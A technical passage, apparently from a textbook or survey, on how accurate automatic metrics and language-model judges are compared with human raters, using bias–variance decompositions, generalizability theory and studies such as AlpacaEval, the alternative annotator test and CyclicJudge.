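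Wei and Jia find that metrics are more accurate than human raters when there are few human judgments and when the systems are close in quality. The model supports the first finding but not the second. The break-even formula does not contain d, the gap in quality between the systems, because a smaller gap makes the metric's bias matter more, just as it does the noise in human judgments. The table shows how often each evaluator would pick the worse system.

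| True gap | 300 judgments per system | 600 judgments, or BERTScore | 2,000 judgments per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 42% | 38% | 29% |
| 1 point | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| 3 points | 10% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At every gap, BERTScore is better than 300 judgments and worse than 2,000. As the gap shrinks, all the error rates approach 50%, so BERTScore's advantage over 300 judgments also shrinks.

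Wei and Jia's main evidence is that the difference in BERTScore was statistically significant in more than half of the pairs where the difference in human ratings was not. But significance only means that the same system would probably score higher on another sample of sentences. With unlimited sentences, every difference in the metric's scores would be significant, including the 27% of 1-point gaps where the wrong system scores higher. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) showed this with real systems by scoring three pairs on larger and larger test sets with CometKiwi, a neural metric that needs no reference. The gap in scores stayed about the same while the p-value kept falling.

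Requiring significance makes a metric more reliable because it screens out the smallest score gaps. In the 2021 Microsoft data, it raised agreement with human rankings from 83.4% to 95.1% for COMET, another neural metric, and from 74.6% to 83.4% for BLEU. BLEU and the human raters still ranked one in six of the remaining pairs differently.

Several studies have found that metrics agree poorly with people on close pairs. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked at pairs of summarisers whose ROUGE-1 scores (a count of shared single words) differed by less than 0.5, the average improvement claimed in recent papers. On two data sets, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.08 and 0.0, which means that ROUGE and people preferred the same system about 54% and 50% of the time. For BERTScore, agreement fell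 from about 88% on all pairs to 71% on the closest fifth. (The 88% is far above Wei and Jia's result for BERTScore on the same collection of summaries, perhaps because Deutsch and colleagues used only the ratings for relevance.)

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues grouped 6,530 pairs of translation systems by the size of the score gap. A lead of 0.27 BLEU points predicted the human preference no better than a coin toss, while a lead of 2.34 points predicted it 80% of the time. A CometKiwi lead of 0.85 points predicted it 90% of the time, an accuracy BLEU never reached.

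These results count against the metrics only if the human rankings are correct, and on close pairs they are often wrong. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge, citing Wei and Jia, that there may be too few human judgments to reach a firm conclusion. On one data set, the closest fifth of their pairs contains only 24 pairs, so each agreement figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) shows how unstable results from small groups can be. Among the German-to-English systems of 2019, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

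The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions. In more than half of the cases where BLEU found a significant difference of up to 3 points, the human ratings showed no significant difference. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn count these cases as BLEU's errors, while Wei and Jia would say that the human evaluation may have been too small. More than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics in the study. The metrics may have common biases, as Mathur and colleagues conclude, but an inconclusive human evaluation would also make several good metrics look wrong at once.

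The Microsoft data allow a rough comparison of COMET's accuracy with that of the human ratings. COMET agreed with the human ranking on 83.4% of all 3,344 pairs and on 96.5% of the 1,717 where the human difference was significant, so it agreed on about 70% of the other 1,627. If COMET and the human ratings made independent errors and were equally accurate on those 1,627 pairs, each would have been right about 81% of the time. With independent errors, COMET was therefore more accurate on these pairs if the human ratings were right less than about 81% of the time, and less accurate if they were right more often.

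The human ratings were inconclusive on 49% of pairs. If true gaps follow a bell curve, this implies that human verdicts on those pairs were right a little under 80% of the time. So COMET was probably about as accurate on close pairs as a human evaluation of roughly 500 sentences per system. The estimate is too rough to show which was more accurate, and because COMET and the raters may have scored many of the same sentences, their errors were probably not fully independent. But it shows that a metric can agree with human verdicts 70% of the time and still be as accurate as they are.

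The pairs with significant human differences cannot be used to test whether a metric is more accurate than a limited number of human judgments, because they exclude the cases where it could have been. They do show that metrics make real mistakes. BLEU ranked 203 of these pairs the wrong way round and scored the worse system higher by a median of 1.3 points, a difference that many researchers would have reported as an improvement.

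Metrics may have an advantage when the systems are closely related in how they were built. Two versions of one system produce similar translations, so much of the metric's bias should affect both equally and cancel. If the typical offset fell from 1.7 points to 0.5, the break-even point would rise from 600 judgments to about 6,600. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues found a similar pattern for BLEU. A 2-point lead matched the human preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated.

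Some of that difference may come from how Microsoft selected the systems. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues explain that the company's developers used BLEU to decide which new versions to send for human evaluation, so the data lack versions that people would have preferred but that scored lower on BLEU. Among pairs of systems that human raters scored significantly differently, BLEU agreed with the raters on 99.4% of comparisons between old and new versions and 90.7% of comparisons with outside systems. COMET, which the developers had not used as their main guide, agreed on 98.1% and 98.4%, so it showed no advantage on related systems. Wei and Jia suggest that metrics may be the only useful guide in ablation studies, where researchers remove one component of a system at a time. Given these results, their suggestion remains plausible but untested.

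WMT's soft pairwise accuracy cannot test their claim either, because it penalizes metrics that are more confident than the human raters. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) designed it this way in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* because they wanted metrics to reproduce human confidence as well as human rankings. Researchers still use it, for example in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026).

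A direct test would take pairs of systems that are close in quality and collect enough ratings to tell which is better. For a gap of 1 point, identifying the better system nine times out of ten takes at least 2,700 ordinary ratings per system. Researchers could then draw smaller samples of, say, 500 ratings and check whether those samples or the metric matched the full evaluation's result more often. The Microsoft evaluations are too small to serve as the full evaluation for such gaps, because each sampled only about 500 sentences.

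## When does a language-model judge match the majority better than one person does?

A language-model judge matches the majority verdict more often than one person does when its bias and net variance add up to less than that person's inconsistency. On comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4 met this condition by a small margin against a single crowdworker, but not against the majority vote of three or five. Judges from 2026 meet it on some tasks and fall far short of it on others.

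A language-model judge is more likely to outperform one human rater on individual items than in comparisons of whole systems, because a single item often has only one human rating, so there is nothing to average.

### The AlpacaEval measurements

AlpacaEval published early measurements of this kind for language-model judges in 2023 and 2024, comparing each judge and each crowdworker with the majority of three other people. Newer models have since replaced all the judges in the table. The values are percentages, and the last column is a new calculation, the disagreement minus the bias.

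| Evaluator | Agreement with the majority | Disagreement | Bias | Variance | Net variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 69.2 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B judge | 67.5 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| One crowdworker | 65.7 | 34.3 | 0 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Claude judge | 65.3 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 62.2 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT judge | 57.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 3.3 |

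The GPT-4 judge's bias and variance add up to 43.0, but it disagrees with the majority only 30.8% of the time. The sum is higher than the disagreement rate because some of the judge's departures from its typical verdict bring it into agreement with the majority.

We can estimate how often each happened. Let x be the percentage of verdicts in which a departure created a disagreement, and y the percentage in which a departure removed one. Then x − y is the net variance, 2.4, and x + y is the estimated variance, 14.6, so x = 8.5 and y = 6.1. Estimates from only four runs overstate the variance, so the true values of x and y are probably somewhat lower. The judge therefore departed from its typical verdict on about 12% of runs when that verdict matched the majority, and on about 21% when it did not. If it had departed equally often on both kinds of item, its disagreement with the majority would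 have been 34.7%, slightly higher than a crowdworker's.

ChatGPT was about as inconsistent as a crowdworker, with a variance of 34.1 compared with 34.3. This inconsistency added only 3.3 points to its disagreement with the majority, because departing from its usual answer removed a disagreement almost as often as it created one. For a crowdworker, every departure counts as an error, because a crowdworker has no bias by definition.

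### What agreement can hide

A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the majority 62.2% of the time. That is 5 points more than ChatGPT and 3.5 points less than a crowdworker, who is in turn 3.5 points below the GPT-4 judge. The rule can do this without reading the answers because crowdworkers also tend to prefer longer ones. High agreement on single items is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can tell good answers from bad ones.

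The longer-answer rule does much worse at ranking systems. AlpacaEval compared each evaluator's ranking of nine chatbots with the human ranking, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge but only 0.27 for the rule. The developers acknowledge that nine chatbots are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is very large for two evaluators whose item-level agreement differs by only 7 points. An evaluator that rewards length will overrate the same wordy chatbots on every item.

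### One judge against one annotator

Suppose we treat the majority verdict as correct. A judge's error is then its bias plus its net variance, while an annotator's error is simply their variance. The judge matches the majority more often when

judge's bias + judge's net variance < annotator's variance

For the GPT-4 judge, the left side is 28.4 + 2.4 = 30.8 and the right side is 34.3, so the judge matches the majority better than one person does. Claude's left side is 34.7, so it does slightly worse than one person. The GPT-4 judge's 3.5-point lead is uncertain because, by a rough calculation, its standard error with about 650 items is a little under 2 points.

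The right side of the inequality depends on the annotator. A judge with a total of 20 would match the majority much better than these crowdworkers do, but not as well as trained annotators who disagree with the majority only 10% of the time.

### Against a majority of three or five

AlpacaEval does not give figures for larger panels, but its results allow an estimate. If every item is equally contested, a leave-one-out error of 34.3% means that each crowdworker picks the true label 73.8% of the time. A majority of three picks it 83.0% of the time, and a majority of five 88.3%. By the compression formula, the GPT-4 judge's 69.2% agreement corresponds to picking the true label 79% of the time, which is more often than one crowdworker but less often than a majority of three.

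The table converts these figures to agreement with the majority vote of three other people. The last column shows the results if people instead split 85–15 on half the items and 55–45 on the rest, which fits the crowdworkers' 65.7% equally well.

| Evaluator | Agreement if all items are equally contested | Agreement if half are 85–15 and half 55–45 |
|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker (measured) | 65.7% | 65.7% |
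| GPT-4 judge (measured) | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Majority of three | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority of five | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| True label | 83.0% | 75.7% |

In both cases the judge is no longer better once three people vote, and five people are clearly better than the judge. Two people are no better than one, since they settle their disagreements at random. The GPT-4 judge therefore loses its advantage between two and three crowdworkers. The bottom row shows that even a perfect judge would agree with a panel of three only 76% to 83% of the time.

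Repeated runs help the judge less than extra votes help people. The majority of four GPT-4 runs agrees with the human majority 71.6% of the time (100 minus the bias of 28.4), which is still no better than three people under the equal-difficulty assumption. However, GPT-4 is cheaper, at $13.60 per thousand verdicts compared with $300 for crowdworkers, so a panel of three people costs about 66 times as much as a single GPT-4 run.

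### Comparing judges with individual experts

Later studies covered more tasks and set rules for deciding when a judge is good enough. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained annotators with relevant expertise scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer, and the judges did the same.

A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 of the 54 did. A consistently harsh judge, such as one that scores everything 0.3 points too low, can still correlate almost perfectly with people. So Han and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two raters agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

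The researchers averaged each judge's kappa with the three annotators, then measured how many standard deviations that average was above or below the average kappa between annotators. They called a judge "human-like" if it was within one standard deviation and "super-consistent" if it was more than one above. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent.

These labels are less informative than the kappas. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, so it is very imprecise. The human average also seems to shift. The annotators' average kappa was 0.801, but a judge with a kappa of 0.780 received a score of −0.04, which would put the average near 0.78.

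Five of the 27 judges that passed agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another, which was a kappa of 0.801. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, at 0.813, and the others were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4.5 and a fine-tuned open model called Bagel 34B. Newer and larger models did not always do better. For instance, GPT-5's chat version had a correlation of 0.809 with the average human score, while the older Llama 3 70B reached 0.880.

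### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, measure how well that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. For verdicts, this is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same answer.
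2. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

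Suppose three people answer A, A and B, and the judge answers A. The judge does better than the person who chose B, because it matches both of the other people and that person matches neither. It ties with each person who chose A, because they gave the same answer.

Calderon and colleagues proved that a judge that always gives the majority answer does at least as well as every annotator on every item. For numeric scores compared by squared distance, the ideal judge gives the mean score. But the majority comes from the people in the study, so a judge scores better if it repeats that panel's chance mistakes.

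The margin lets a judge pass without beating the annotator. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, arguing that people cost more and take longer. With a margin of 0.2, a judge that did better than an expert on 20% of items and worse on 35% could pass, given enough items. Passing therefore does not show that the judge is more accurate, though the test may be a sensible way to decide between using the judge and hiring people.

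The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten data sets. When the prompt contained no examples, at least one model passed on eight of them. With margins below 0.05, the four models examined failed on every data set except one of restaurant star ratings, but with margins above 0.3 they passed on almost all of them.

No model passed the test on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with experts on these comparisons more often than the experts agreed with each other. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of them, and pairs of experts agreed on 66%. The failure does not show that GPT-4o was worse than an expert, because each comparison had only about two ratings, so setting one expert aside usually left a single person to match. In simulations where the judge and the annotators were equally accurate, the judge passed with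 a margin of 0.2 but failed with margins below 0.1.

The other data set without a pass was SummEval, the expert-rated summaries that Wei and Jia also used. It again shows that agreement can mislead. The experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, meaning that the summary did not contradict the article. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top scores and passed on this question, although its scores across the data set correlated only 0.12 with the experts' scores. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would also have passed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels, which would remove most of the benefit of always giving the same score.

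When the prompt included four example ratings, two judges passed on SummEval as a whole. The examples brought the judges' mix of scores closer to the experts'. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from the judges using the scale differently from the experts, a form of bias that a better prompt can reduce.

Judges can also pass on one question and fail on another about the same item. When experts assessed emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine questions. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

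If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the judge with non-experts to see which matches the expert more closely. This shows whether to give the remaining work to the judge or to more crowdworkers, but not whether the judge is as good as another expert.

### Replacing one rating in a panel

The alternative annotator test needs each annotator to rate many of the same items, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues remove this requirement in *ALTRA-TEST* (November 2026). They draw a random sample of items and three human ratings of each, then replace one of the three with the judge's rating. They measure agreement before and after the replacement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. They repeat this on 300 random samples.

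The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, replacing a person with the judge increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than a tenth. If people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. Disagreement on the panel that includes the judge can then rise to 0.44, which means its alpha can fall to 0.56.

Replacing one of three ratings changes two of the three pairs of raters. If the judge uses the labels in the same proportions as people do, it may therefore disagree with a person up to 15% more often than another person would, for example 46% of the time instead of 40%. Agreement rises only if the judge disagrees with people less often than people disagree with each other.

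Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. When they asked the models to reason before answering, 71 of the 201 combinations of judge and data set (35%) passed. In 49 of those 71, the panel agreed more after the replacement. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised the pass rate to 47%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had several chances to pass by luck.

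Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 data sets with at least one prompt, and the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, the same number as the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. The table shows alpha on five data sets when the models reasoned before answering.

| Task | Three people | With Gemini 3.1 Pro replacing one | With GPT-5.6 Terra replacing one | Result |
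|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant star ratings | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Every judge passes |
| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 | Gemini passes, GPT fails |
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 | Every judge fails |
| Image captions, rated by experts | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 | Every judge fails |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 | Every judge fails |

The SummEval result suggests progress since the earlier study. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat all three experts in the alternative annotator test, even with the stricter margin of 0.1.

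Language-model judges lost to people for different reasons on different tasks. The experts who rated image captions were so consistent that even a small bias made a judge lose. With a different prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra's agreement with the experts reached 0.86, just below the 0.87 among the experts themselves, and it still narrowly failed. People disagreed a great deal about persuasiveness, which should have made them easy to beat, but the judges' ratings were even further from theirs, so the judges' bias must have been large. On loneliness, people were consistent and the judges' ratings were far from theirs.

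Omar and colleagues could check their test against correct answers on one data set, where the task is to say what a photograph shows. The average person was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. The test allows a larger loss when people disagree more, so in simulations where agreement between people (alpha) was below 0.05, a judge that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. The random judge never passed when alpha was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes several of their own data sets on preferences between images, voices or videos.

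Whether a judge passes also depends on which test is used. On the data sets where both tests could run, they gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. Almost the same number of judges passed each test, 44 and 42, but they were often different judges. On a data set about irony, nine judges passed the newer test and none passed the older one.

### How many people is a current judge worth?

Agreement among language-model judges doesn't show whether they match the majority better than one person does. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether 26 models encouraged unhealthy attachment in conversations with users. The ranking of the models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced it as judge, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, but all three judges could share a bias.

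The replacement tests compare a judge with one person, not with a majority. We can still make a rough estimate for larger panels by treating the alpha values as correlations and assuming that the judge and the people make independent errors. On MultiPref, a data set of preferences between chatbot answers, alpha rose from 0.28 to 0.33 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person. Because the replacement affects two of the three pairs, the judge's agreement with a person is about 0.28 + 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.355. Its squared correlation with the true score is then 0.355²/0.28 = 0.45. For the average of n people, the standard formula is

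n × 0.28 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.28)

which gives 0.44 for two people and 0.54 for three. On this task, Gemini 3.1 Pro is worth about two people. The same calculation gives about two experts for SummEval and about seven people for restaurant star ratings, although rounding in the published figures means that the last number could be anywhere from 4 to 16.

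## What counts as a repeat, and how does the choice move error between bias and variance?

A judge's bias and variance depend on what changes from one repeat to the next. If we rerun the same model with the same prompt, only the errors that change between runs count as variance, and the rest count as bias. If each repeat uses a different model, the quirks of individual models count as variance too.

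Repeats can differ in the random seed, the order of the two answers, the prompt wording, the judge model or the test items. AlpacaEval's repeats varied the seed and the order, while Wei and Jia's varied the test items, so their variance figures measure different things.

### One set of scores, two decompositions

Suppose three judges give each of three summaries a score out of ten. Each score in the table is a judge's average over many runs, and scores from single runs have a variance of 0.5 around that average.

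| Summary | True score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average of the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

If we always use judge A, the scores are 3, 2 and 1 points too high, so the average squared bias is (9 + 4 + 1)/3 = 4.67. The same calculation gives 1.67 for judge B and 0.67 for judge C, and the three figures average 2.33.

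Now suppose we pick one of the judges at random for each repeat. The main prediction becomes the average of the judges, which is 1 point too high on every summary, so the squared bias is 1. The differences between the judges add 1.33 to the variance.

| What changes between repeats | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run (averaged over the three judges) | 2.33 | 0.50 | 2.83 |
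| The judge and the run | 1.00 | 1.83 | 2.83 |

Moving 1.33 from one column to the other matters because averaging over repeats removes variance but not bias, though the move doesn't make any single score more accurate. Averaging many runs of judge A leaves an error of 4.67, while spreading the runs over all three judges leaves an error of only 1. But judge C alone has a bias of 0.67, so anyone who knew that C was the best judge would do better to use only C.

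Resampling the summaries changes the split again. When we use judge A to estimate a system's average quality, its average error of 2 points persists however many summaries we add. Its errors on individual summaries are up to 1 point above or below that average, and these differences average out. So 4 of A's mean squared error of 4.67 is bias, and 0.67 is variance.

### Estimating the components

In practice we have a few runs from a few judges. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* applies it to AI evaluation.

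Suppose the nine scores above are single runs, and the three judges are a sample from a larger pool. The calculation goes like this:

1. Average each judge's scores. The averages are 7, 6 and 5, and the overall average is 6.
2. Compute the mean square for judges: 3 × (1² + 0² + 1²)/2 = 3. The 3 is the number of summaries, and the 2 is the number of judges minus one.
3. Do the same for summaries, whose averages are 4, 6 and 8: 3 × (2² + 0² + 2²)/2 = 12.
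4. From each score, subtract the summary's average and the judge's typical distance from the overall average. The squares of what remains add up to 6. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives a residual variance of 1.5.
5. Remove the residual's contribution from the other two mean squares. The judge variance is (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5, and the summary variance is (12 − 1.5)/3 = 3.5.

We can use these estimates to choose the number of judges. If the same judges score every summary, a lenient judge raises all the scores equally, so only the residual variance affects the ranking. With one judge, the share of variance that reflects real differences between summaries is 3.5/(3.5 + 1.5) = 0.70. With three, the residual variance falls to 0.5 and the share rises to 0.88. If a different judge scored each summary, differences in leniency would also affect the ranking, and the one-judge share would drop to 3.5/5.5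 = 0.64.

The calculation never uses the true scores, so it cannot detect that the three judges together are 1 point too high. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a biased judge can be perfectly reliable in this sense, and that two judges can agree because they share a bias. The residual also mixes a judge's stable reaction to a particular summary with chance variation between runs. Separating the two requires running each judge at least twice on each summary.

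Researchers have to decide which sources of variation to treat as samples. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three families of prompts as a sample of the strategies people commonly use. Its claim that prompts contributed little variance is therefore meant to cover untested prompts too, although three families is a small sample to generalize from.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

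Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide inconsistency in human judgment in much the same way. They use "noise" for any unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, which for an automatic evaluator corresponds to variance. *Precision in the Face of Noise* illustrates their terms with doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy. Level noise is a consistent difference between doctors, as when one always outlines larger areas than the others. Pattern noise arises when doctors respond differently to particular kinds of tumour. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences such as tiredness. System noise is the total, and its square equals the square of level noise plus the square of pattern noise.

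In the example, the judge variance of 0.5 is level noise and the residual variance of 1.5 is pattern noise, which includes occasion noise. With one fixed judge, level noise and the stable part of pattern noise become bias, and only occasion noise remains as variance.

The same choice arises for human labels. If the same few people label a whole test set, their shared leniency becomes part of the reference, but it counts as noise if a repeat would use new people. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* measured level and pattern noise in the labels of two test sets and found that this noise could change the measured performance of systems such as ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant amount.

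### Drawing the judge from a pool

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured these components for five language models that judged one another's answers and their own. Each model wrote ten answers to each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, and all five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores of the two leading models.

| Judge | Score for Gemini 3 Flash | Score for GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
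|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | 0.19 |
| Average | 8.75 | 8.72 | 0.03 |

Gemini's scores as a judge are almost 2 points higher than Qwen's, but this is level noise and has little effect on the lead. GPT-5.2 is the only judge that prefers GPT-5.2. If it is our only judge, that preference is a bias, and adding questions will not remove it. If we draw judges from the pool, the preference is part of the variance.

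Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a model's average score when we draw K judges at random from a pool of T and use them throughout:

variance = s/n + g/(nm) + e/(nmK) + (j/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

Here n is the number of questions and m is the number of answers per question. The variance components are s for differences between questions, g for differences between answers to the same question, e for the residual and j for differences between judges. For Gemini 3 Flash, s is 0.408, g is about zero, e is 0.661 and j is 0.435. With one judge and one answer per question, the total variance is 0.005 + 0 + 0.008 + 0.435 = 0.449. Ten answers per question would reduce it only to 0.441, because j does not depend on the number of answers. Using all five judges with one answer per question would reduce it to 0.007.

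Differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance for every model on MT-Bench. That figure overstates the problem for rankings because it includes level noise, which cancels when one judge scores every model. The variance between judges averages 0.53 across the five models. By a new calculation from the published scores, about 0.32 of this is level noise. The other 0.21 is pattern noise, which can change the ranking.

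The top model often differed from the top model in the full data from all five judges. The next table shows how often this happened. A call is one score from one judge.

| Assignment of judges | 5 calls per question | 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 7% |
| All five judges for each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

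With one judge, ten times as many calls made no difference. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotation, which beats random assignment because each judge scores equally often, so the judges' average offsets cancel exactly. It also beats using all five judges on each answer because the same number of calls covers five times as many answers.

These percentages measure agreement with the panel, not with people, so they would not reveal a bias that all five judges share. The top two models were only 0.03 points apart, which made changes at the top likely. On MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, a single judge changed the top model only 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did.

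A single correction for each judge's leniency would not work across test sets either. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but gave scores below the panel average on MindEval. An offset that looks like level noise within one test set can be pattern noise across several.

### Changing the seed, the order or the wording

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much the same judge's verdicts vary. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, with the order of the answers randomised. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was 1. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so the judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs.

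On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most frequent verdict on the task. This is the variance under zero-one loss, and the study reports it as 86% self-agreement. The variance was concentrated in a minority of tasks. Each judge had eight tasks on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed from its most frequent one. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight other tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten others.

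The two judges' most frequent verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76%. Using 50 runs had already removed most of the chance variation for both judges. Two single runs of the same judge, which still contain that variation, would agree at most about 82% of the time, according to a new calculation from the results for each task. On the seven tasks where the judges' most frequent verdicts differed, at least one judge must have been wrong, and more runs would not correct the error. With only 29 tasks, the 76% has a standard error of about 8 points.

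A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Yagubyan counts a single verdict as incorrect if it differs from the majority, and estimates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 such verdicts. But on tasks where the judge's usual answer is wrong, some of those verdicts are right.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variance from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variance to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process the same request. If the order of the answers still changed between runs, that would have contributed too.

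Answer order is the clearest example of how a bias can become variance. Suppose answer A is better, and a judge picks it 95% of the time when it comes first but only 35% when it comes second. If A always comes second, the judge's main prediction is wrong and its error is 65%. If we randomise the order, the judge picks A 65% of the time, so its main prediction is right and its error is 35%, all of it variance. A majority vote over many randomised runs would then remove the error. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends randomising the order for this reason, and adds that swapping the answers also exposes the bias, because the judge's choice changes.

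Majority voting over 50 runs did not remove the judge's preference in Yagubyan's study, because the preference was consistent. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 21 of 29 tasks, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Yagubyan reports this as a position bias, but the order was random, and GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A while GPT-4o had written every answer B. It seems more likely that the judge preferred its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges it may have, or that those answers were better.

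A second prompt, which reworded the request for a verdict and added an instruction to think step by step, changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and task. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because each majority rested on only 20 runs and many tasks were close. Still, when an evaluation uses a single prompt, the effects of that prompt count as bias, because repeating it would not reveal them.

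The judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times. Variation between runs made up 45% of the variance in these scores. This share depends on the answers as well as the judges. Nearly all the answers were good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little real variation to detect. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.6 points, and the same judges would have looked much more reliable on answers of mixed quality.

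### Consistent scores that disagree with people

A judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still inaccurate. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* explains that Kahneman and colleagues make the same point about people. Inconsistency implies error, but people can also be consistently wrong.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two models small enough to run on a personal computer. The models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. GPT-2, a very small language model, had written the answers in response to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions.

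| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average error, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one. Its average squared error was at least 27.7², or 768, because the average of squares cannot be smaller than the square of the average. Its variance between runs was at most about 13, based on the standard deviations Tiwari reports. Almost all the error was therefore bias, so running it more than three times would have made little difference.

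Subtracting 23 points from all of LLaMA's scores would remove its leniency but leave its correlation with human scores at 0.275. LLaMA's scores tracked human scores fairly well on factual questions (a correlation of 0.59) but hardly at all on mathematics (0.03). Noise in the human scores cannot explain such low correlations, because the nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. That average is remarkably high for ratings of written answers, and the argument assumes that the nine people rated independently.

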